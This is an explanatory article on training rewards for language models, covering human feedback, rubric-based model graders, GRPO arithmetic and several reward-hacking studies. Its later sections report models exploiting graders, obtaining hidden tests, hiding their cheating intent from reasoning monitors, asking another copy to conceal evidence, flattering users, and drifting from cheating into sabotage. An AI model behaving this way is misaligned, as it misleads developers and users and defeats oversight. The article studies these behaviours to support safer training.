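The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that relying on human judgement limits how good a model can become. They are concerned with prejudgement, in which a person rates an action before seeing its results. If a strategy is better than it looks, raters will mark it down, and training will make the model less likely to use it. They want the reward to come from what happens in the world. Silver made a related point about training data at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, where Physics World reported him saying that giving AI the knowledge humans already have does not explain how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

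The objection applies to the research plans in Ye and Benton's experiment, because the expert scored each plan without anyone carrying it out. It applies less to the stories, because a reader's response is much of what the writer is after. Raters can still reward what pleases them in the moment over what is good for them, as happened with the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

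Defenders of human feedback reply that people can judge work they could not produce. The raters in the backflip experiment could not have worked out how to move the robot's joints. Training that began with experts' scores also produced a Putnam result well above the best contestant's. But those experts did not have to work under contest conditions, so this doesn't show that people can reliably mark mathematics that no expert could do. A backflip and a proof are complete when the rater sees them, whereas a business plan may take years to succeed or fail.

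The second part of the reply is that AI systems can help people judge. DeepSeek's experts worked with machine-written critiques, but the paper doesn't report how much time these saved or whether they made the scores more accurate. Ye and Benton cite more direct experiments. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers, and McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) found that model-written critiques helped catch bugs in other models' work. Ye and Benton also cite Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained on human feedback learned to mislead people. A model trained the same way to help people judge could also mislead them, so its help is most useful when the person can check each point, such as a specific claimed error in a proof.

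### What users keep

Users of a coding agent see the consequences of its work, so their later actions offer a compromise between human judgement and rewards from the world. But users seldom leave a clear record. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, studied about 38,000 conversations with the coding agent OpenHands. They divided the conversations into 151,837 segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent reported that it had finished. They could measure code survival for only 4% of the segments. Code survival is the share of the agent's lines still present when the user merged the finished change into the project.

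To learn from the other 96%, the researchers defined 24 features, called Critic Rubrics, that a reader could recognise from the conversation alone. Some describe the agent's behaviour, such as misunderstanding the request or skipping tests, and others describe the user's reply, such as a correction or a sign of frustration. OpenAI's o3 model labelled every segment without being given any information about what happened to the code. A smaller model, the critic, was then trained to predict both the features and whether the code survived.

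A critic trained only on benchmark tasks with unit tests could not predict which code users would keep. Given one segment whose code survived and one whose code didn't, it ranked them correctly 45% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Training on real conversations raised this to 65% with survival labels alone and 69% with the 24 features added. Passing tests therefore seems to be a poor guide to what users keep, even though it is also a real-world outcome. However, adding the features lowered the critic's score from 64% to 58% when it had to predict whether users merged the change.

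The critic was more useful for choosing among finished attempts. On 148 software repair tasks that an agent sometimes solved and sometimes failed, a random pick from eight attempts succeeded 57.9% of the time. The critic trained on survival alone raised this to 63.6%, and the one that also learned the features raised it to 73.8%.

Using the critic to choose training data made little difference. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a coding model on equal numbers of segments chosen in three ways and tested it on 500 repair tasks. The model solved 46.6% before training, 46.2% after training on random segments and 47.8% after training on the critic's choices. The critic's gain over the score before training was six tasks, which could be due to chance. Training on segments whose code users had kept in full raised the score to 50.4%, so choosing segments by what users had kept worked better than choosing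 them by the critic's predictions. None of these runs used the critic as a reward in reinforcement learning.

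## Experiments with model graders and written criteria

A language model can grade another model's attempts without first learning to predict thousands of human choices. Developers often call this grader an LLM judge. They usually give it a rubric, a list of written criteria, because "does the answer list the danger signs?" is easier to settle than "how good is this answer?" The judge's score replaces the verifier's result in GRPO. When people write the criteria, they write them once per task rather than for each attempt.

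### Scoring one answer

Suppose a parent writes that a two-month-old baby has a temperature of 38.5 °C and asks what to do. An invented rubric for grading the answer has five criteria, one of them negative. For each criterion, the grader reads the question and the answer and replies yes or no.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get medical care straight away | +5 | Yes | 5 |
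| Explains that fever at this age can mean a serious infection | +2 | No | 0 |
| Lists danger signs, such as trouble breathing | +2 | Yes | 2 |
| Uses plain language | +1 | Yes | 1 |
| Recommends a dose of ibuprofen | −3 | Yes | −3 |

The answer earns 5 points. To compare questions with different rubrics, a program divides the points by the most an answer could earn:

reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of the positive weights

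In this example, the score is 5/10, or 0.5. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this rule is used in HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. An answer that only recommended the ibuprofen would get −0.3, which a developer can raise to 0 to keep rewards between 0 and 1.

The same paper also tries turning negative criteria around. "Does not recommend a dose of ibuprofen" would then earn 3 points, and the answer would get 8/13, or 0.62. An empty answer would get 0.23 for avoiding the mistake. But GRPO would learn the same thing from either version, because turning a criterion around only shifts and rescales every score for the question, and the advantage removes both changes. (Raising negative scores to 0 breaks this equivalence.)

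If three other answers in the group score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, the example answer gets an advantage of −0.45. Without the ibuprofen, it would have scored 0.8 and had an advantage of +0.55. A pass-fail reward that required all five criteria would have given every answer zero.

A criterion's weight affects learning only when the answers in a group differ on that criterion. If all four answers send the parent to a doctor, those 5 points cancel out when GRPO subtracts the mean, and the criteria with smaller weights determine the advantages. The same happens if none of them does, so the model can't learn a step it never takes from a heavy weight alone.

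### Sixteen principles for every request

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used a model's judgement as a training signal in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), before rubrics of this kind were common. The researchers wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. In the first stage, a model criticised and revised its own answers. The feedback step then went as follows.

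1. The assistant writes two responses to a request designed to provoke harmful behaviour.
2. A program picks one of 16 written principles at random. One of them asks which response a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give.
3. A feedback model reads the conversation, the principle and the two responses, labelled A and B, and the program records the probability of each letter.
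4. A reward model learns to predict these probabilities, and its scores then guide reinforcement learning.

If the feedback model gives A a probability of 60% and B 20%, the reward model is trained to give A a 75% chance of being better. This worked much better than training it to treat A as certainly better. When the feedback model reasoned in writing first, its probabilities were almost always close to 0% or 100%, so the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%.

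The feedback model made 182,831 comparisons about harm, while people supplied 135,296 about helpfulness. Human raters found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for both. However, the comparison was biased towards AI feedback, because the raters were told to prefer answers that engaged with the request, while the older human labels had probably rewarded evasive ones. Bai and colleagues also found that too much training produced harsh replies and stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

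### A rubric for each question

A general principle doesn't specify the facts that a particular answer needs, so *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave each question its own criteria. The researchers, at Scale AI, collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. They used OpenAI models to turn a reference answer to each question into a rubric, with an average of 7.5 criteria. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o mini graded them.

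The main baseline was a grader that rated each answer from 1 to 10 without criteria. The best rubric method beat it by a relative margin of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than criteria written for each question.

In another experiment, the team trained on part of HealthBench and tested on 1,000 of its other questions. This separates the effect of the criteria from that of the reference answer.

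| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, no reference answer | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Showing the grader a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning that answer into criteria added 4.2 more. Much of the 31% gain over a rating made without either may therefore come from knowledge in the reference answers, and a smaller part from the list format. Criteria written by people did about as well as those written by a model that had a reference answer.

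The strength of the model that wrote the rubrics mattered less. Without reference answers, rubrics written by GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2%, and rubrics written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model led to 31.9%.

HealthBench is itself a rubric test, and in the main comparison GPT-4o mini both graded the answers and supplied the training reward. Some of the HealthBench gain could therefore come from learning to produce answers that GPT-4o mini scores highly. The gain on GPQA-Diamond was smaller, but it is better evidence of improvement that doesn't depend on the grader, because that test has fixed answers.

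Gunjal and colleagues also compared two ways of combining the criteria. In one, the grader checked each criterion separately and a program added up the weights. In the other, the grader read the whole rubric and gave a single rating. The second method did best overall. Fixed weights make the reward easier to inspect, but the researchers found them hard to tune. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while removing the criteria about common mistakes left it unchanged. Using only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%.

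### One verdict or many

Whether separate checks are better depends on how often the grader makes mistakes. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) studied this at the AI company Cohere in *Soft-SVeRL*, using requests whose constraints a program can check exactly, such as writing three bullet points without the word "travel". A model grader provided the training reward, and the researchers used the exact program only to measure the results.

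A yes-or-no verdict has a variance of at most 1/4. If a grader gives K separate verdicts and its errors are independent, the variance of their average is at most 1/(4K). Eight criteria thus reduce the largest possible standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.18. The noise falls by less if the grader makes the same mistake on several criteria. A response that fails one of the eight criteria also still earns 0.875 from a perfect grader, even though it hasn't done what the user asked. Dash and colleagues prove that a checklist gives a more accurate update when the drop in noise outweighs the error from this partial credit.

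GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, graded responses from the untrained student. When it judged a whole response at once, it accepted 48% of the correct ones and 34% of the wrong ones, so its verdict was a weak indicator of correctness. When it judged one constraint at a time, it accepted 87% of those the response met and 28% of those it didn't. Some of the apparent mistakes on whole responses were reasonable objections. For example, a grader might reject a list of science fiction for including *1984*, which many people class as political fiction, while the program checks only the length of the list and the closing phrase.

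The student, a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, started at 73.9% on IFEval, a test of 541 such requests. With the 20B grader, it reached 84.2% when trained on the share of criteria met and 80.8% when trained on one verdict per response. With the larger GPT-OSS-120B as grader, the single verdict did slightly better, 85.6% to 85.0%. The student reached 88.9% when trained on the exact program's results.

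The checklist itself mattered as much as the grader. These are the IFEval scores after 200 training steps:

| Source of the checklist | 20B grader | 120B grader |
|---|---|---|
| The untrained student | 75.1% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4% | 84.0% |
| The true constraints | 85.9% | 86.6% |

The exact program reached 87.2% at the same point. When the grader had the true constraints, its mistakes accounted for a gap of only about one percentage point, so most of the model graders' shortfall came from checklists that left out or misstated requirements.

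### Partial credit with and without a control

Rewarding a model only when it meets every criterion can work better than rewarding the share of criteria it meets. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues at Meta, 2025) compared the two rewards by training Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions. Its test counts a response only if it meets every criterion. The model scored 58.1% with the all-or-nothing reward, a gain of 6.7 points, compared with 53.6% when rewarded for the share of criteria met and 55.7% with a mixture of the two.

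The all-or-nothing reward had an advantage because it matched the test exactly. The model also already met every criterion about half the time, so many groups would have contained both passes and failures. This agrees with the programming experiments, in which credit for each test passed helped little on tasks the model could already solve.

Long tasks with tools ought to suit partial credit better. In April 2026, Scale AI reported an experiment on such tasks in *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO* (Dumitru, Rane and colleagues). The company trained Qwen2.5-14B on 3,000 tasks involving calendars, databases, email and customer records. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each attempt on each criterion, and the reward was the share of essential criteria that the attempt passed.

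| Measure on MCP Atlas, a test of tool use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of criteria covered | 23.5% | 30.4% |
| Tasks with a score of at least 0.50 | 15.8% | 31.9% |
| Tasks with a score of at least 0.75 | 7.7% | 17.3% |

After training, the model repeated fewer calls and more often stopped when it had finished. Partial credit can reward an attempt that is only partly right, such as one sample in which the model correctly found when a support employee had last logged in but then looked for customer feedback in a tool for share prices.

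Dumitru and colleagues write that the rubric gave a much richer signal than a pass or a fail, and that without it most training batches would have taught the model nothing. But they compare the trained model only with the untrained one. They report no run with a pass-fail reward on the same tasks, so the results show that the training worked but don't show whether partial credit was the reason.

Scale AI's own figures also cast doubt on the claim about batches. It reports that more than 85% of attempts don't fully solve the task. If the pass rate were 15% on every task, 73% of groups of eight would still contain both a pass and a failure. The share would be lower if the successes came from a few easy tasks, but the article doesn't report how they were spread across tasks. Scale AI also has a commercial interest in the result, and the article ends by inviting enquiries about its training dataset.

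### Criteria that change as the model improves

Even a good rubric provides no training signal once every answer meets it, because the advantages are then all zero. Small differences in score can also be misleading, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores and so magnifies the differences that remain, including those caused by the grader's mistakes.

In *EvoRubrics*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to answer medical questions while training a second to write new grading criteria. Both used the same base model, with a small set of separate parameters for each role. At every step, an outside grader, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored each answer against several new rubrics. The answering model's reward was its average score. The rubric writer's reward had four equal parts: how widely its criteria spread the answers' scores, how varied the criteria were, how closely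 they resembled physicians' criteria, and how much they helped the answering model revise its answers.

The spread alone would be a poor goal, because a criterion about whether an answer contains a semicolon might divide the group evenly but have nothing to do with medicine. The comparison with the physicians' criteria is meant to prevent this.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine |
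|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 56.0% |
| Physicians' fixed criteria | 27.8% | 42.2% |
| Changing criteria, compared with the physicians' | 36.6% | 60.5% |
| Changing criteria, no comparison | 34.0% | 41.7% |

The second test, from *Rubrics as Rewards*, used medical questions from other sources. Training on fixed criteria made the model worse on this test, and so did training on changing criteria without the physicians' rubrics to constrain them. Ding and colleagues describe the version without physicians' rubrics as having no external supervision, but DeepSeek-V3.2 still graded every answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 also graded the tests, and the team ran each experiment only once, with models of at most 8 billion parameters.

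Related experiments suggest that how the criteria change matters. In *EvoRubric* (2026), a baseline whose criteria evolved externally averaged 53.2, hardly more than the 52.9 for fixed criteria. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) found that a rubric writer supervised the student better after training on the student's latest answers. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) updates the student only on groups of answers whose scores differ enough, and trains the rubric writer on cases where the rubric failed to separate the answers.

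### Agreement with human graders

Developers usually compare a model grader's verdicts with people's before relying on it. Scale Labs' *TutorBench*, which tests how well models tutor students, uses 15,220 criteria that experienced tutors wrote for 1,490 examples. A response earns 5 points or 1 point for desirable behaviour and loses 5 for a critical failure, such as giving away the answer when the student wanted a hint. On 250 examples that people had also marked, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the human raters at a rate of 0.78, compared with 0.75 between human raters.

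The grader therefore matched people about as well as they matched each other. If agreement means the share of identical verdicts, the calculation used for the InstructGPT contractors implies that a person is right 85% of the time and the grader 90%. With about ten criteria per example, the grader would give roughly one wrong verdict per response. If the grader and the raters tend to make the same mistakes, both are less accurate than this.

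A grader's random mistakes mostly slow learning down, because they partly cancel out over many attempts. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous in training than in testing. Suppose a grader always accepts a certain kind of bad answer, which makes up one in every 1,000 ordinary answers. A check on 250 examples has a 78% chance of including none of them, and even a very large check would show a loss of only 0.1 percentage points in agreement. But a training run of 100,000 attempts would produce about 100 of them. Each would tend to score above its group's average, so GRPO would soon make such answers common.

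High agreement on ordinary answers thus describes the grader at the start of training. A better check would have people mark answers from later in the run, especially those with the highest scores. (The next section describes cases in which models learned to exploit their graders.)

### Graders no stronger than the student

A grader can help train a model on a task the grader can't do itself, as long as it accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. Suppose a model answers correctly 20% of the time, and the grader accepts 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Then 33% of the accepted answers are right, so reinforcing them should improve the model at first. If the grader accepted 80% of both, the accepted answers would be no better than the rest.

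A copy of the student model can grade the student's answers when checking an answer is easier than producing one. This is often the case when the work breaks down into small, visible requirements, or when the grader only needs to confirm a specific error that has already been found, as in DeepSeekMath-V2. It is less likely when a check depends on a fact that neither model has learned. The copy is also likely to accept the wrong answers that the student gives most often.

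Written criteria can give the grader an advantage over the student by providing information that the student lacks. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had a model write research plans while a frozen copy of the same model graded them. Another model had extracted each research goal from a published paper, along with ten criteria for a good plan. Only the grader saw the criteria, some of which covered features that the goal didn't mention. The grader also checked each relevant part of a plan for general faults, such as vagueness or a weak rationale.

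In a 225-hour study, machine learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the goals and approved 84% of the criteria. Their preference is stronger evidence that the plans improved than a higher score from the model grader would have been, but nobody carried out the plans. Early in the project, the plans grew much longer, because a longer plan is more likely to touch on each criterion and model graders tend to favour length. Goel and colleagues therefore penalised plans that exceeded a strict length limit.

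The grader was no stronger than the student, but the criteria contained knowledge from the papers, so part of the information in the scores came from outside the model. A score based on ten criteria has 11 possible values, so it can carry at most 3.5 bits of information about a plan.

Dash and colleagues found no such benefit when they used the untrained student as a fixed grader. The student's IFEval score after training was 73.8%, unchanged apart from rounding. The checklist mostly restated the request, which the student could already read, so the grader's only possible advantage was that checking a response might be easier than writing one. The student was also a smaller model than the one that wrote the research plans, and either difference could explain the result.

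When the grader shares its parameters with the model being trained, it changes during training too. The reward can then rise because the answers improve or because the grader approves more of them. In Dash and colleagues' first attempt, the IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps, a pattern they call "always-yes collapse".

They stabilised training by adding examples with known verdicts, reusing recent verdicts on which repeated checks mostly agreed, and penalising yes votes on responses that had failed the checklist. With eight votes per criterion, the score rose about three points to 77.0% after 100 steps, compared with a gain of ten points from the separate 20B grader in a longer run. The smaller gain still depended on correct verdicts from outside the model.

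## Incidents and stress tests in which the reward was gamed

Reward hacking means scoring well on a reward without doing what its designers wanted it to measure. Training encourages it wherever it is possible, because GRPO reinforces any attempt that scores above its group's average, whether the score came from good work or a flaw in the scoring. Each kind of reward has its own flaws, and most kinds can both accept bad work and reject good work.

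| Reward | Bad work that can score well | Good work that can score badly |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key, tests or proof checker | A right answer from wrong reasoning, or a program that meets a specification weaker than the task | A correct solution that a faulty test rejects |
| Partial credit | An attempt that completes the easy parts and skips the hard one | An unfinished attempt at the only method that could succeed |
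| Teacher's token grades | Any text the teacher gives a high probability, including endless repetition | A sound step that the teacher would have worded differently |
| Human approval | Flattery | An accurate but unwelcome answer |
| Model grader with a rubric | Text that touches on each criterion without meeting it | An answer whose strengths no criterion covers |

### Why quality can fall while the score rises

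An imperfect score and true quality usually improve together at first, because an untrained model has many obvious faults and fixing them raises both. Later, more of the remaining ways to raise the score depend on the scorer's mistakes, which leads to what researchers call over-optimisation. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it for reward models in 2022, using a second "gold" reward model to stand in for true quality. According to *Rubric Dropout* (2026), they found that the gold score rises, peaks and then declines as training continues.

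*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model grader's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias comes from preferences unrelated to the task, such as a preference for long or flattering answers. Noise mostly slows learning, whereas training can increase the bias. As an invented example, suppose training has moved the model a distance d, its true quality is 4d − d², and the bias is d².

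| Distance, d | Score | True quality | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The score rises by 4 at every step, so it doesn't show that quality peaked at a distance of 2. To see the peak, a developer needs a second measurement that training has not been optimizing.

### One student, two graders

Researchers at Scale AI made such a measurement in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o mini as the grader in one run for each subject and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in the other. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which never supplied a reward, then marked the same answers against the same criteria.

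With the weak grader, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the grader had newly accepted. The share of these that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, this share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

A check before training would have given little warning. GPT-4o mini wrongly marked a criterion as met in only about 10% of its verdicts on the untrained model's medical answers, taking the panel's majority verdict as correct.

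On HealthBench, the medical model trained with the weak grader peaked at 29.3% after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving when training ended, with a score of 31.6%.

Both graders made the same kinds of mistake. They marked a two-part criterion as met when the answer satisfied only one part, gave credit for claims the answer never stated, or accepted answers that covered the general topic but not the specific point. GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the other grader, but in nearly the same proportions.

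More accurate grading did not fix flaws in the rubrics. The panel of three models preferred the medical model trained with the strong grader to the untrained model on 85.8% of questions when judging with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without it. On a seven-point scale, training raised the answers' scores by 1.07 points for completeness but lowered them by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

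The researchers suggest that this happened because of how the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should mention is easier than listing every way it might mislead, which nobody can do. The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, and the team ran each configuration only once. The panel also consisted of models, which may miss some of the same problems as the graders.

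Using three leading models to mark every criterion is expensive, so the team also looked for a cheaper way to decide when to stop training. They had the student write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how probable those answers were with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities narrows as the student learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training score peaked at or near the end of every run, so the team could not have used it to decide when to stop.

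### A proof checker with weak specifications

Dafny's checker is much more reliable than a model grader, but it can only check a program against the specification it is given. In Tan's first experiment with Dafny, a 7-billion-parameter model received a reward of 1 for a program that passed the proof check, 0.1 for one that only compiled, and 0 otherwise. Programs that altered the specification or switched off the check also received 0. On 265 held-out problems, the average reward finished at 53.9%, a little below its peak.

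Tan then read the model's programs for five of those problems. One specification required only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returned zero passed. Another problem included a helper function that already computed the answer, and the model called it. Dafny correctly accepted both programs, because both met their specifications. Five problems are too few to show how much of the 53.9% came from such tasks, but the figure overstates how well the model had learned to write verified programs.

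To remove these tasks, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 Dafny problems on their difficulty, how faithfully the specification matched the task, and how much of the solution the specification gave away; 1,149 passed. On this harder set, the average held-out reward rose to 24.7% and then fell to 9.7% by the end of training. In a later setup, a 30-billion-parameter model could try each problem up to four times and read Dafny's error messages between attempts. The share of problems it solved rose from 5.4% to 31.1%.

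The 9.7% is an average reward, while the 31.1% is the share of problems solved within four tries. A model whose programs compiled 97% of the time but never passed the check would also have an average reward of 9.7%. The model, the training software and the reward also changed between the two runs, so Tan warns against crediting the improvement to the error messages alone. In the logged validation attempts, 87 of the 90 successes came on the first try, which shows that the model had become better at writing a first version but had hardly learned to repair a failed one.

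Filtering made a pass better evidence that the model had done the intended work, but it also made passes rarer. Many of the tasks that had helped the model start learning were ones it could pass without doing that work.

### Hidden requirements and cheating

Tests can also be too strict. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming task and five are correct, but the test also demands an exact error message that the task never mentioned. One correct attempt happens to use that wording and gets an advantage of +2.65. The other four correct attempts get −0.38, the same as the three wrong ones. In such cases, finding out what the test expects becomes the most reliable way to pass. (Graders make this kind of mistake too. In about 7% of its verdicts on medical answers, GPT-4o mini rejected a criterion that most of Scale AI's panel accepted.)

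Cheating can also make a model's ability hard to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, meaning how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used a strategy the task ruled out. In some tasks, the model got hold of hidden tests or of source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

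| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The same attempts give estimates that differ more than 20-fold, and METR considers none of them robust. If these tests had supplied a training reward, every undetected cheat would have counted as a success. But METR tested a finished model, so its results don't show which part of training produced the behaviour. METR also notes that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

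In 2025 research, OpenAI described similar behaviour during the training of agents that had to make a program's unit tests pass. In one run, the agent discovered two hacks that affected nearly all of its training environments. A second model, which read the agent's reasoning and actions, was very good at flagging attempts at such hacks.

Incidents like these show that a failure can happen, but not how often it does. Developers rarely report how many training runs had no incidents, and nobody can report cheating that went undetected. A company that monitors its models closely may also disclose more incidents than one that doesn't. METR's detection rate is a better measure, but it applies only to one set of tasks and one way of running the model.

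### Thumbs up for flattery

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. VentureBeat (2025) reported that users saw ChatGPT praise virtually any idea, however impractical or harmful. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

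The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that the main reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.58. If they make up 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. The change happens at about 43%, even though both rewards still score the answers as before.

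OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The model did well on standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but such trials relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward, so they shared a weakness with it. OpenAI released the model even though some expert testers said it felt slightly off.

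OpenAI began the release on 24 April and finished it the next day. On Sunday 27 April, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. It began restoring the earlier version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later. The company has since said that it will test for sycophancy before each release and that it can block a release because of problems with a model's behaviour.

This account comes from OpenAI, the company responsible, which called it an early assessment. Several changes went out together, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed. Still, the case shows that extra information about what people like can make a model worse for them.

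### From cheating to sabotage

In November 2025, Anthropic published evidence that a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks may also start to misbehave elsewhere. Its researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to game its rewards, then continued training it on real programming tasks. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that models that learned to trick their rewards could drift into deception and sabotage.

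The hints made the model more likely to find the hacks. The experiment therefore tests what can happen after a model learns to cheat, and doesn't estimate how often models would learn to cheat in ordinary training.

According to the article, strict instructions not to hack made the other misbehaviour more likely. This may be because, when the prompt forbids cheating but training still rewards it, each successful cheat also reinforces disobeying an instruction. If so, a developer who knows about a loophole should close it, not just tell the model not to use it.

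### Keeping the reasoning out of the reward

Reasoning models often write down that they intend to cheat, but penalising them when they do can discourage the admission more reliably than the cheating. Suppose that in 100 attempts at a task, a model fails 60, passes 30 properly, cheats in 9 and says so in its reasoning, and cheats in 1 without mentioning it. If a grader reads the reasoning and gives those 9 attempts a reward of zero, each gets an advantage of −0.67. The attempt with the unmentioned cheat gets +1.49, the same as one that passed properly.

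In 2025, OpenAI found that models under enough pressure learned to hide their intentions in their written reasoning and still cheated substantially, according to the blogger thezvi's summary in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. A monitor can still read the reasoning, as long as its findings don't affect the reward.

In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning that include this separation. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the company recommends hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, using AI agents and human reviewers to clean the training data, and adjusting graders to penalise attempts to exploit the environment. The newspaper reports no measurements of how well these recommendations work.

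The advice about reasoning has some outside support. METR considers it a good sign that OpenAI did not train GPT-5.6 Sol against its chain of thought and that the model's misbehaviour was easy to see. METR would worry more if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR already included attempts to have another copy of the model conceal evidence. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now evaluates during training how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

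### Approving a step before its results are known

Some hacks take several steps. Suppose an agent must write tests for a program, then write the program, and is rewarded if the program passes them. If the program passes trivial tests 95% of the time and thorough ones 40% of the time, training will favour trivial tests.

MONA, a method that Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, removes this incentive. An overseer scores each step by how useful it looks for the rest of the task, and the agent gets no reward for what happens later. If the overseer gives thorough tests 0.9 and trivial ones 0.1, the agent learns to write thorough tests, because an easier pass later earns it nothing. In the researchers' experiment on such a task, ordinary reinforcement learning led to the hack and MONA avoided it.

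Silver and Sutton's objection to prejudgement applies to MONA. If a strategy works for reasons the overseer doesn't see, the agent gets no reward for the strategy's success and may never learn it. MONA also doesn't stop single-step hacks, such as flattering the overseer.

### More criteria and more loopholes

Supporters of richer feedback can argue that it closes loopholes, since a reader who compared Tan's zero-returning program with the original task would have rejected it at once. Sceptics can reply that every additional score can be exploited too, as the thumbs-up ratings were. How the scores are combined matters a lot. If a rubric has ten criteria, each with an independent 10% chance of containing a loophole, the chance that at least one does is 65%.

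If the reward is the sum of the scores on each criterion, a model can gain points from a loophole in any one of them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) adds that points from easy criteria can make up for failing a critical one. Under the invented rubric for the feverish baby, an answer that never sends the parent to a doctor could still earn half the points. The paper also describes putting criteria in groups and giving an answer credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it. A loophole in one criterion then earns nothing unless the answer also meets the others in the group. But each group is a small pass-fail reward, and if it contains too many hard criteria, all the answers will fail it and the model will learn nothing from it.

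Some remedies keep the summed score but try to make its flaws harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the rubric keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training starts. Developers can also add criteria against known tricks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that He and colleagues proposed this after seeing models write long evaluations of their own answers to fool the grader. None of these methods helps with unanticipated faults.

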